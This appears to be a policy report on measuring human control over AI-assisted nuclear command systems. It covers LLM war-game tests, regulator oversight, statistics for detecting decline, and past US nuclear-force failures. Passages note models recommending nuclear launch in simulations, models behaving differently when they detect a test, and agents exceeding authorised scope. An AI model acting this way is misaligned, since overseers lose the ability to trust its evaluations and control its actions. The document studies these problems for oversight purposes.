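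Test results can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of language and scenario. In one scenario, the model advised a country that was already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. In the prompt, however, the country's leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, so the high rates show little about how models would advise in a real crisis. The large shifts between versions of the same question are more informative, because they show how much a test in one language and one wording could miss.

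### What a simulated choice shows about a nuclear system

A choice in one of these simulations is evidence about one version of a model, given specific instructions and a specific list of options. It does not give the probability that a real system would start a nuclear war. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

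A military tool would also have different instructions, documents and software around it. Its users could ask for more information or consult an ally, options that Jensen and colleagues did not offer. They say any model in service therefore needs its own evaluation. They also had no answers from human experts for comparison, so their study cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than the officers they might advise.

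The simulations are more relevant to advice than to launch authority. Payne said in the same interview that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. If an advisory tool recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, the options a leader sees could depend on which run the staff happened to use. Assessors can check for this variation by running the same scenarios many times, in several wordings, on the tool the staff actually use.

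### Rising capability and the pressure to delegate

General-purpose models have improved very quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 60-fold increase in under two and a half years, although METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

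METR's current tasks no longer measure the strongest models well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A reference set for a nuclear-relevant system could reach a similar limit. Once the software gets every case right, the set can show a decline but not further improvement, so assessors need harder cases.

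As AI models become more capable, organisations are more tempted to leave tasks to them, though the added capability does not itself erode human control, since officers may be just as able to refuse a better model's output as before. An organisation has little reason to delegate a task to software that does it badly, but once the software does it faster and better than the staff, a human check starts to look like waste.

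Long describes how this could happen in small steps. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions. Planners could put the same material on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software offer information that the president seems to be looking for, and finally have it recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably carries more risk than the one before.

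A president could also order an attack and delegate its execution to autonomous systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, imagines a president approving a single attack option. Autonomous systems already in the region would then strike without separate approval for each target. Vaddi says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but that people may see benefits in it in 30 years.

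When an AI component's capability jumps, assessors should therefore examine permissions and daily practice sooner, but they should not record the jump itself as a decline in control.

### When a model recognises a test

A serious weakness of all these tests is that a language model or agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An invented country or an unusually tidy scenario could reveal the test. Good results might then not reflect how the model behaves in service. Assessors cannot fully solve this problem by writing better tests, because they cannot be sure which details the model is responding to.

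Varying the tests helps to some extent. Assessors can change the names, language, wording and deadlines, and mix test cases with copies of ordinary work so that the tests stand out less. If the model's behaviour changes with details that should not matter, assessors know not to rely on any single result.

Assessors can also compare test results with operational records. If an agent never opened a forbidden file in 1,000 tests but tried to do so 6 times in a month of real work, the tests missed something. The agent must not be able to alter these records. But the records will mostly cover routine work, so they cannot show how the software would behave in a nuclear crisis.

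Restricted permissions offer firmer protection because they do not depend on predicting what the software will do. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. A warning tool with no connection to the alert network cannot send an alert, however it behaves outside testing. But permissions cannot prevent bad advice. A language model that can only write summaries can still leave out the one report that contradicts the others, and the commander will find out only if someone reads the originals.

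## Telling a trend from noise and deciding when to act

A crew that catches 80% of injected false warnings on average might catch 43 out of 50 in one quarter and 36 in the next by chance. Assessors who acted on every dip would retrain crews for no reason, and commanders would soon stop listening to them. But if assessors waited until a decline was beyond doubt, it might already have lasted for years. They need to decide in advance how often to measure, what to compare each result with, and which results require action.

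### A schedule of reviews

The schedule below is a proposal.

| When | What assessors do |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Collect logs of software versions, permissions, rejected outputs and real false alarms |
| Every quarter | Test crews with false and valid warnings, and measure decision time and data recovery |
| Every year | Weigh all the results for each function, interview crews and judge whether anything must change |
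| Every three years | Score every function afresh, run the paired exercise and replace outdated test cases |
| After a software change, a change of doctrine or an incident | Repeat every test whose result the event could have affected |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil power reactors, reviews them at similar intervals. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, requires continuous, quarterly and yearly reviews of each plant. A separate NRC procedure (2026) adds a team inspection of 64 to 81 hours every three years to check how well the operator finds and corrects its own problems. According to NRC guidance from 2023, the frequent reviews are informal and need few resources. Keeping reviews simple matters for nuclear weapons crews too, because a quarterly review that took a month to prepare would soon be abandoned.

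A change of doctrine can weaken human control without any change to the software. If a government decided that its missiles must be able to launch before incoming warheads arrived, officers would have less time to check a warning. When the software changes, assessors should test crews before the new version enters service and again about three months later, because crews rely on software more as they use it. An extra review should not delay the next regular one.

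### Why the baseline stays fixed

Suppose the share of false warnings that crews catch falls by 3 percentage points a year, from 80% to 65% over five years. If the rule allows a fall of up to 5 points from the previous year, crews will pass every time, because each year's lower result becomes the standard for the next. By the fifth year they will confirm 35% of false warnings, compared with 20% at the start. If the rule instead allowed a fall of up to 5 points from a fixed baseline of 80%, crews would fail in the second year, when they caught 74%.

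Assessors may need a new baseline when the test cases change, but not when the software changes, because the software's effect on the crew is what they want to detect. To compare the old and new cases, they can give both sets to the same crews in the same quarter. If crews catch 80% of the false warnings in the old set and 74% in the new one, a later score of 74% on the new set means that nothing has changed. This comparison needs many cases, because an error in it would carry over into every later result.

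### A slow decline over six quarters

In an invented example, assessors inject 50 false warnings per quarter across several crews, and the target is to catch 80% of them. The crews catch 39 in the first quarter and one fewer each quarter after that, so their score falls from 78% to 68% in two-point steps.

The standard error measures how much a quarterly score typically varies by chance:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

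A common rule is to act only when a score falls more than three standard errors below the target, which here means below 63%, but these crews never score that low. Comparing each quarter with the previous one would be even less useful, because each fall is 2 points and scores from two quarters typically differ by about 8 points by chance alone.

Assessors can detect the decline by adding up the shortfalls. The statistician E. S. Page proposed this method, the cumulative sum, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. One version is:

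S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

Here z(t) is the shortfall from the target in quarter t, measured in standard errors. The sum S starts at 0, and assessors treat any value above 4 as an alarm. Subtracting 0.5 each quarter keeps small chance shortfalls from adding up. The sum never goes below 0, so a run of good quarters can't hide a later decline.

| Quarter | Caught out of 50 | Score | Shortfall z | Sum S |
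|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 78% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 76% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 37 | 74% | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 36 | 72% | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 35 | 70% | 1.77 | 2.95 |
| 6 | 34 | 68% | 2.12 | 4.57 |

In the sixth quarter, the sum is 2.95 + 2.12 − 0.5 = 4.57, and the alarm goes off. If the crews had stayed at 80%, an alarm would occur by chance only about once in 60 to 80 years. An alarm level of 3 would not have detected this decline any sooner and would cause nearly three times as many false alarms.

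The yearly judgement could have given an earlier hint. After four quarters, the crews had caught 150 of 200 false warnings, or 75%. Crews whose true rate was 80% would catch 150 or fewer about one year in 20. This is enough evidence to order more tests, though probably not to withdraw software that crews depend on.

After an alarm, assessors would still have to look for the cause of the decline. They would check whether the cases had become harder, then run the drill without the machine to test for lost skill.

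### The cost in data

Assessors may also want to compare two separate periods, such as the year before a software update and the year after. The number of false warnings they need in each period is approximately:

n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true catch rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.645 limits the chance of reporting a fall when there is none to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

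To detect a fall from 80% to 65%, assessors need about 109 false warnings in each period. At 50 a quarter, each period must last just over two quarters. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, they need about 343, or almost seven quarters. This second fall is only five percentage points, but it doubles the share of false warnings that crews confirm, from 5% to 10%. Assessors could inject more false warnings to get an answer sooner, but this would take up crews' time and might teach them to doubt real warnings.

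Large exercises provide even less data. A command post that runs one each quarter takes five years to complete 20. If nothing goes wrong in any of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), by the same calculation as for software with a clean test record.

### Pooled crews, repeated tests and many indicators

The 50 warnings in the example might come from ten crews with five each. Pooling the results makes the trend easier to see but can hide a weak crew. If nine crews catch 85% and the tenth catches 35%, the pooled score is 80%.

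Five warnings are too few to judge a single crew. A crew that catches 80% on average will catch two or fewer out of five about 6% of the time, so with ten such crews there is a 45% chance that at least one will do so in a given quarter. Assessors should add up each crew's results over a year before judging it. With 20 warnings, a crew that catches 80% on average would almost never catch 10 or fewer, whereas a crew that catches 35% usually would.

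The calculations also assume that each result is independent, but a tired crew may miss several false warnings in one night. If results from the same night have a correlation of 0.2, testing each crew with five warnings that night multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The standard error rises from 5.7 points to 7.6, and the cumulative sum in the example reaches only 2.77 by the sixth quarter. If scores then stayed at 68%, the alarm would go off in the eighth quarter. Spreading each crew's tests over several nights would shorten the delay.

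Testing the same people every year lets assessors compare each crew with its own past results and ignore lasting differences between crews. But people get better at taking the test, which can hide a decline in how they work on an ordinary shift. Each quarter, assessors should include some officers who have not taken the test before and report their results separately.

False alarms become more likely as assessors watch more indicators. With 20 independent indicators and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Cutting the chance for each indicator to 0.25% would bring the overall chance back to about 5%, but assessors would then need 235 false warnings in each period, instead of 109, to detect the fall from 80% to 65%. A less demanding solution is to run fresh tests after a first alarm and order major changes only if those tests confirm it.

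### The Reactor Oversight Process in 2026

Detecting a decline achieves little if nobody has to respond. The NRC had this problem before 2000, when it rated each reactor about once every two years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a low rating could put a plant on a watch list but led to little beyond observation. The same report says the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last ten years on that list. The NRC replaced this system with the Reactor Oversight Process, which rates every reactor each quarter and prescribes a response to each level of performance.

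Plant operators report their own indicators. NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public ones (security indicators are secret), including unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation and performance in emergency drills. The NRC compares each with fixed thresholds and gives it a colour. Green means performance in the expected range, white means outside that range, and yellow and red mean a growing loss of safety margin. Inspection findings get the same four colours. At least two NRC inspectors work at each plant, and specialist teams visit to check what the indicators do not cover.

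The colours then place each plant in one of five categories, as the NRC manual sets out:

| Result | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Standard inspections only |
| White | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| One yellow | A broader inspection and a meeting with the NRC's regional head |
| Several yellows or one red | A still larger inspection, written commitments, and a meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months |
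| Unacceptable performance overall | An order to shut down the plant |

Five of the 95 US reactors were in the second performance category for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category*, NucNet).

The process has some safeguards against ending scrutiny too early. If an indicator returns to green before inspectors have completed their follow-up, the NRC opens a finding of the original colour to keep the case open. A plant in the fourth category stays there until inspectors have confirmed the promised improvements, which typically take longer than several quarters. NRC staff can depart from the prescribed responses only with the approval of the agency's executive director, who must inform the commissioners. However, most of the formal sanctions in the fourth category are optional.

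#### Fewer inspections

The NRC weakened parts of the process in 2026. In January, the commissioners decided that several white findings together would no longer put a plant in the third category (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). White findings that operators identify themselves also stopped counting towards a plant's category, though the NRC still follows them up.

In March the commissioners approved larger cuts to inspections. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the total reduction in baseline inspection hours as 38%, which includes changes made in 2025 and changes to the security programme. King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, sets out the staff's case. A typical site with two reactors had needed about 2,012 hours of inspection a year. Over 25 years, the yearly number of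 events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 were running at roughly half their rate in the first five years. Congress, in a 2024 law, and President Trump, in an executive order, had also told the NRC to reduce the burden on industry.

Critics think the cuts leave too much to the operators. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN report on the proposals, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane pointed to the "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant.

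The commissioners also decided to stop leading the mock attacks that test security at the plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will run these drills after 2028, with the NRC observing. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists compared the future drills to professional wrestling, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. The NRC replied that conflicts of interest would matter much less because the drills would be for training and would no longer be graded pass or fail. This may make them better training, but without a pass-or-fail result they are a poor way to detect a decline in security.

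The NRC has good evidence that plants have become safer. But that evidence comes from years with more inspection, so it cannot show that plants will stay as safe with less. King accepts that the trends do not yield an exact number of inspection hours. A later *Staff Requirements* memo (Herrera, 2026) recorded that the commissioners would let staff readjust inspections after a significant decline in safety. With fewer inspections, though, the NRC may take longer to notice a decline. The NRC's stated aim in *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) is to find the causes of declining performance before it poses an undue risk.

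Changing which findings are recorded could make a trend harder to detect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for a wider problem with human performance when a site has at least 20 related findings in 12 months. It now plans to document fewer findings of very low significance, so a site could reach 20 later, or never, even if its performance had not improved. The commissioners have asked staff to reconsider the threshold. Assessors of human control would face the same problem if they changed what counted as an error partway through a series of assessments.

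### From findings to required actions

The table adapts the NRC's approach to human control over a nuclear-relevant system. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Finding | Required action | When assessors close the case |
|---|---|---|
| All results are in the expected range | Continue the normal tests | No case to close |
| One indicator raises an alarm | Find the cause within a quarter, run fresh tests, and retrain crews or correct the display | Fresh tests find no decline, or crews meet the target for two quarters |
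| Fresh tests confirm the decline, or two indicators for the same function raise alarms | Restore the earlier software or the missing check, and give crews more time | Crews meet the target for a year |
| Crews confirm most false warnings, or cannot finish the prescribed check in time | Suspend the function and use the fallback | Crews pass every test before the function returns |
| Nobody can refuse the output, or a decline persists after two attempts to correct it | Remove the function | It returns only through the approval process for a new system |

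This scheme adds up alarms within a function, which the NRC no longer does for whites. A crew that has lost a little time and a little skill may be in more trouble than either result alone suggests. Errors that crews report themselves should also count towards the trend, but commanders should not punish the officers who report them, because that will stop the reports.

Assessors also need a rule for missed tests. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) rated the NRC red on completing its own baseline inspections and attributed the rating to the government shutdown. That explanation may be fair, but the missed inspections still provided no information. If assessors miss a quarter's tests, they should record the quarter as missing, carry the cumulative sum forward unchanged and run the tests as soon as they can.

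The comparison with reactors doesn't hold at the strictest level. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down while other plants supply the electricity, but a state that switched off its missile warning would leave its leaders unable to detect an attack, which could itself be dangerous in a crisis. "Remove the function" therefore has to mean returning to a fallback that crews have recently practised. Assessors should treat the lack of a working fallback as a serious finding long before they need to remove anything.

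The NRC also has decades of accident analysis to help it decide how much risk a yellow or red represents, but nobody can yet say how much the risk of nuclear war rises when crews catch 65% of false warnings instead of 80%. The thresholds would be matters of judgement, so assessors and commanders should agree on them before seeing any results. Otherwise a commander with a bad result could argue that the threshold was too strict.

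### Findings that need no statistics

Suppose a warning tool used to wait for an officer's approval before sending an alert, but an update makes it send the alert after 30 seconds unless the officer stops it. Assessors can establish this by reading the settings and testing an isolated copy once. They need statistics to judge an officer, who may catch one false warning and miss the next, but this tool will send the alert every time nobody intervenes. Waiting for drill scores to fall would prolong the danger, because crews might keep scoring 80% when they are awake and at their desks for the test.

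Other losses are just as plain. If the prescribed check takes longer than the deadline allows, officers cannot complete it. If someone has disconnected the only telephone line to a radar station, officers have lost that independent source. If an agent has gained permission to alter target lists, that counts as a loss even if the agent has not used it. In each case, assessors should require action on the day they confirm the fact, without waiting for the quarterly results.

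Similarly, the NRC requires 20 findings before it identifies a wider problem with human performance, but a single finding can be enough if it shows that fear of raising safety concerns affects more than one worker.

If a crew on real duty confirms a false warning as real, assessors should begin an incident review immediately, even though one event cannot establish a trend. A single failure in a drill does not require the same response, because crews that meet the target still fail to recognize one false warning in five.

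## What existing nuclear reviews and inspections have caught and missed

American nuclear forces already undergo many assessments. Inspectors visit their bases, laboratories examine their warheads, and missile crews take frequent tests. If any of these checks could detect people losing control over automated systems, a new assessment might only need to extend that check.

| Assessment | What it measures | How often | Who runs it | Would it show erosion of human control? |
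|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety inspection | Whether a unit handles, guards and maintains its weapons by the rules | About every two years | Armed services' inspectors, sometimes with a Pentagon agency | Only if people broke a rule while inspectors watched |
| Weapon safety review | Whether a weapon's design and procedures prevent accidents and unauthorised use | About every five years | Government weapons specialists | Only if a change weakened the weapon's own safeguards |
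| Stockpile assessment | Whether warheads are safe and would work | Every year | Heads of the three weapons laboratories and of Strategic Command | No |
| SI 526-01 reporting | Weapons' reliability and accuracy, and crews' success in carrying out orders | Every year | Armed services, for Strategic Command | Only if crews became worse at carrying out orders |
| Fail-safe review | Safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use | Twice since 1990 | Outside committees with access to secrets | Possibly, but too rarely to show a trend |

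### Safe weapons and working warheads

"Surety" is the Pentagon's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Surety inspectors watch crews load and guard weapons, read the maintenance records and check that nobody is ever alone with a weapon. Safety reviews cover similar questions about the weapon's design. The inspections and reviews therefore test whether someone could use a weapon without authority, which is one part of the ability to withhold nuclear use. They do not test whether the people with that authority, or their advisers, would recognise a false warning.

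The annual stockpile assessment has less to do with human control. In it, the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable without explosive testing. Under a separate law, published by GovInfo, the head of Strategic Command also assesses how progress in buying and renewing nuclear equipment affects operations. That assessment might reveal that a new radar is behind schedule, but not that a crew has stopped reading its existing one.

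An earlier US law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set up a panel to review the laboratories' stockpile certification every year, including whether the criteria were still adequate. Assessments of human control would need the same check on their criteria, because a test that suited old warning software may miss the typical errors of its replacement.

### How Strategic Command scores its crews

Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01, from June 2020, tells the armed services how to test nuclear weapons and report the results. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law. Its director, Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes what the copy reveals. (He is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.)

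The instruction requires a figure for the reliability of "command and control procedures". This is the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message, the coded order to use nuclear weapons, and take every necessary step within the time limit. The clock runs from the transmission of the message, through decoding, authentication and unlocking, to the release of the weapon. Suppose that, in an invented year of exercises, commanders send 200 valid messages, of which 196 arrive, and crews complete every step in time for 190:

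reliability = (196/200) × (190/196) = 0.98 × 0.969 ≈ 0.95

Each service chooses how to combine its results over time, subject to Strategic Command's approval. It may use a weighted, moving or cumulative average, and the choice affects how soon a decline shows. If crews score 98% for nine years and 88% in the tenth, with the same number of tests each year, the cumulative average falls only to 97%, while a three-year moving average falls to about 95%.

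Hayes's main complaint is that Strategic Command leaves the crew figure out of its estimate of how likely a weapon is to reach its target. He points out that if a missile works 90% of the time and crews succeed 85% of the time, the combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, not 0.90. War planners should care about the combined chance, but for detecting trends it is better to keep the two figures separate, because a more reliable missile could otherwise hide a less reliable crew. The instruction gives identifying "deficiencies and/or trends" as the reason for collecting the crew figure.

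It is the closest public precedent for measuring people in NC3 year after year, and its record-keeping is good. The services must report every change in procedure and its effect on the mission. Their weapon test databases must explain failures and exclusions in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

However, the figure measures only the ability to carry out an order and omits how often crews would act on a false one. Because the definition counts only valid messages, a crew that would act on any message, forged or genuine, could score 100%. A competent crew would reject a forgery at authentication, which is one of the timed steps, but the figure would not reflect this. Hayes likewise finds that Strategic Command's calculations provide no information about negative control.

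No public source describes a routine American test that reports how often crews reject false orders or how often warning officers reject false alarms, though secret exercises may include one. Assessors could measure this cheaply by mixing invalid messages and orders to stop into exercises on isolated equipment, then reporting the rejections beside the existing figure. This would still cover only part of human control, because a launch crew's job is to judge whether an order is authentic, not whether the warning behind it was true.

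Hayes also doubts that peacetime percentages mean much. Under the instruction, the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos is green at 99% and red below 96%. Hayes cites Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that links would fail and recover throughout an attack, so no single probability could describe them. This is a strong objection to using the grades to predict performance in a war, but a weaker one to using them to track trends, since a link that drops from 99% to 95% in peacetime has got worse however it would perform in an attack. Hayes's worry that confidence in such figures could make a president readier to use nuclear weapons is plausible, but he offers no evidence from actual decisions.

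The instruction also predates most of the AI that Strategic Command now wants. Hayes proposes adding the software's rates of false alarms and missed detections, its resistance to deception, and the timing of people's interactions with it. Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

### Two fail-safe reviews in three decades

A fail-safe review covers more aspects of human control than any of these routine assessments. The term "fail safe" dates back to at least 1958, when the US Air Force used it for a plan under which bombers would launch on alert but turn back unless they received a further order. In February 1990, Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each overhaul their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

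Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, appointed an advisory committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Much of its 1992 report is still secret. The fullest public guide is the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The committee had to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and also carry out an authorised order promptly. Its review therefore covered both halves of the always/never rule, unlike SI 526-01. The committee heard from experts outside government, used red teams and took account of dissenting views.

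The clearest result was that the Navy installed the coded control devices the committee had recommended for missiles on submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. NTI found very little about what became of the idea of devices to destroy a missile after launch, or of most of the recommendations on command and communications. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn whether a review had changed how officers judge a warning than to confirm that control devices exist.

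Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the review was to cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and warning and attack-assessment systems, and to look for ways to prevent mistaken use, "including through false warning of an attack". This second task is close to assessing human control.

None of the review's findings appears to be public. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, assumed that Congress had not heard them either, but NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI's account is probably more reliable, because NTI worked with Congress on the original mandate. Berghofer adds that, as of October 2025, the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review or acting on it.

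Both organisations want regular reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Berghofer argues that even good safeguards become unreliable unless states keep adapting them to new threats, and that AI and cyberattacks make this more urgent. She also expects closer legislative oversight to make governments apply their safety measures more strictly. NTI adds that a state can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a review would be worth having even if no rival did the same.

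Berghofer knows of no comprehensive review outside the United States, though other countries have related arrangements. French law separates the chain of people who secure the weapons from the chain that would carry out an order. The French government reports to parliament on the system and last made a substantial update in 2024, in response to threats to information systems. Britain has a secretive group that appears to monitor and audit weaknesses across its nuclear forces. Berghofer considers both countries' safeguards strong. She praises France for explaining its system publicly without giving away secrets. Britain has no single document setting out its measures, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust. No public evidence shows that either country tests whether its officers can still reject a machine's mistake.

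NTI defines fail-safe reviews as "periodic", yet the American reports came 32 years apart. Two serious failures of nuclear discipline, at Minot and Malmstrom, happened between them.

### Six warheads at Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, in two racks of six. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and sending them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. None should have had a nuclear warhead, but all six on one rack did.

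The storage building held missiles with and without warheads, and the airmen who collected the racks did not inspect every missile. The team that towed the racks to the bomber did not check the missiles either, and controllers did not look up their status. The bomber's radar navigator inspected only the rack without warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot and for hours the next day at Barksdale without the guards that nuclear weapons require. About 36 hours passed before airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads.

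The wing at Minot was certified for nuclear work at the time, and the Air Force withdrew the certification afterwards. Its own investigators blamed declining compliance with weapons-handling rules at both bases. In June 2008 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said that the Air Force's nuclear focus had been slipping for over a decade, and that others had identified the problem but the service had not dealt with it effectively. The warning signs had reached senior people, but nobody was required to respond to them by a set date.

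Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, explained how such a decline can happen without anyone intending it. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he studied how American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the process "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

Drift begins with rules that planners write for the worst case, when every unit depends on the others. On most days the units work apart and the full procedure seems to waste time, so each develops a shorter routine to suit its own work. Newcomers learn that routine as normal practice. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules, and one day it has to rely on that assumption. In Iraq, orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. Helicopter crews had got used to entering earlier,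 but the fighter pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft there.

Minot fits this pattern well. If each of four checks independently missed one error in 20, only about 6 errors in a million would get past all four. But the checks are not independent when each crew checks less carefully because it trusts the other three. The same could happen when a warning centre installs AI. Officers may check less because the software has already examined the data, while the software's managers rely on the officers to catch its mistakes.

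After the flight, and the discovery in March 2008 that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear-related parts to Taiwan, the Air Force put its bombers and missiles under one new command and inspected them far more. Retired general Larry Welch and retired admiral John Harvey, who led an independent review for the Department of Defense (2014), judged this response necessary and credited it with repairing broken procedures. But they found that attention soon faded in many areas, and that inspections meant to support the work had become a goal of their own, which they summed up as "inspection is the mission".

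### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly tests. PBS reported that the exams covered emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*, and investigators eventually examined 100 for possible involvement.

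Officers shared test answers by text message and photograph. The main inquiry confirmed misconduct in 79 of the 88 cases it reviewed. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown: 28 officers had sent and received answers, 30 had received test information, five had known and kept quiet, and smaller groups made up the rest.

The military discovered the cheating by accident. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, head of the Air Force's bomber and missile command, said in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that investigators found test material while searching officers' phones in a drug case. The phones held signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. The official report acknowledged that the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug case, according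 to Newstalk KGVO.

Other assessments during those two years did not reveal it. The base failed a surety inspection in August 2013, but because security forces made mistakes in an exercise, not because of its launch crews. Welch had also led an earlier, broadly favourable assessment of the Air Force's nuclear work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force's nuclear unit* could not establish whether that assessment had missed signs of trouble or the Air Force had interpreted it too optimistically.

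The officers could have passed without the answers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, in some cases as the only criterion, and crews felt they had to get 100% every time. An officer at another missile base told Michigan Public (2014) that a score of 90% would have made him "a D student". At Malmstrom, commanders demanded high marks while "tacitly condoning" rule-bending, according to the investigators' report, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter.

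Officers at Malmstrom deliberately manipulated a measure on which their careers depended. This differs from the practical drift at Minot, where crews cut corners on work that seemed routine. Assessors can find drift by watching ordinary work, but manipulation requires a different test because it makes the records they would normally rely on less reliable.

When the scandal broke, Strategic Command ordered the whole missile force to take a new test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6% of 472 officers passed, in line with past averages. This is good evidence that most officers knew the material. It also means that pass rates could not have exposed the cheating. Suppose honest officers answer 97% of questions correctly, on an invented test with 30 questions and a pass mark of 27. The shares who pass and who get everything right are:

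P(pass) ≈ 0.99

P(perfect score) = 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

If cheating raised the share of perfect scores from 40% to 90%, the pass rate might barely have changed, but anyone who looked at the full spread of scores would have had reason to ask questions.

The Air Force then made tests pass-fail and stopped recording individual scores. This removed the reward for perfect scores, but it also made declines in performance harder to see. If a crew force's average fell from 99% to 92%, most of its officers would still have the same record. It would have been better to keep the scores where promotion boards could never see them.

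Investigators found no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. When a reporter asked whether they had asked individuals there directly, Wilson said they had questioned focus groups, and that he had asked every crew member about "potentially disqualifying information". Since a search of phones had exposed the cheating at Malmstrom, the lack of evidence elsewhere is only mildly reassuring.

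### Faults that inspectors did find

Inspections are useful despite these two cases. In May 2008, inspectors failed Minot's bomber wing because of poor security during simulated attacks, and the wing passed a second inspection that August. The inspection that Malmstrom failed in 2013 also found a real weakness, even though the inspectors missed the cheating. The published cases make inspections look less effective than they are, because a fault that inspectors find early and a unit quietly repairs rarely leads to a public inquiry.

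The reviews of 2014 went deeper than routine inspections. Welch and Harvey's team and a separate internal team visited all the operational nuclear bases in the United States and interviewed more than a thousand people, who spoke openly. Both teams judged the deterrent safe, secure and effective, the defense secretary noted in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (2014). But they also found problems that the usual measures had hidden. Senior leaders counted the submarines on patrol and the missiles on alert, and crews kept those numbers up by working harder to make up for shortages of parts and trained staff. A measure of human control could hide a decline in the same way. Crews might keep catching false warnings for a while by working longer hours, so assessors should record how hard crews work as well as how well they catch false warnings.

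The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) reports that people stopped reporting some problems because nobody had ever fixed them. Other problems were common knowledge in the field, but leaders never heard about them. In some cases, a repair had made matters worse. A drop in complaints could therefore mean that a unit had improved or that its people had given up on reporting problems, and assessors would have to interview crews to find out which.

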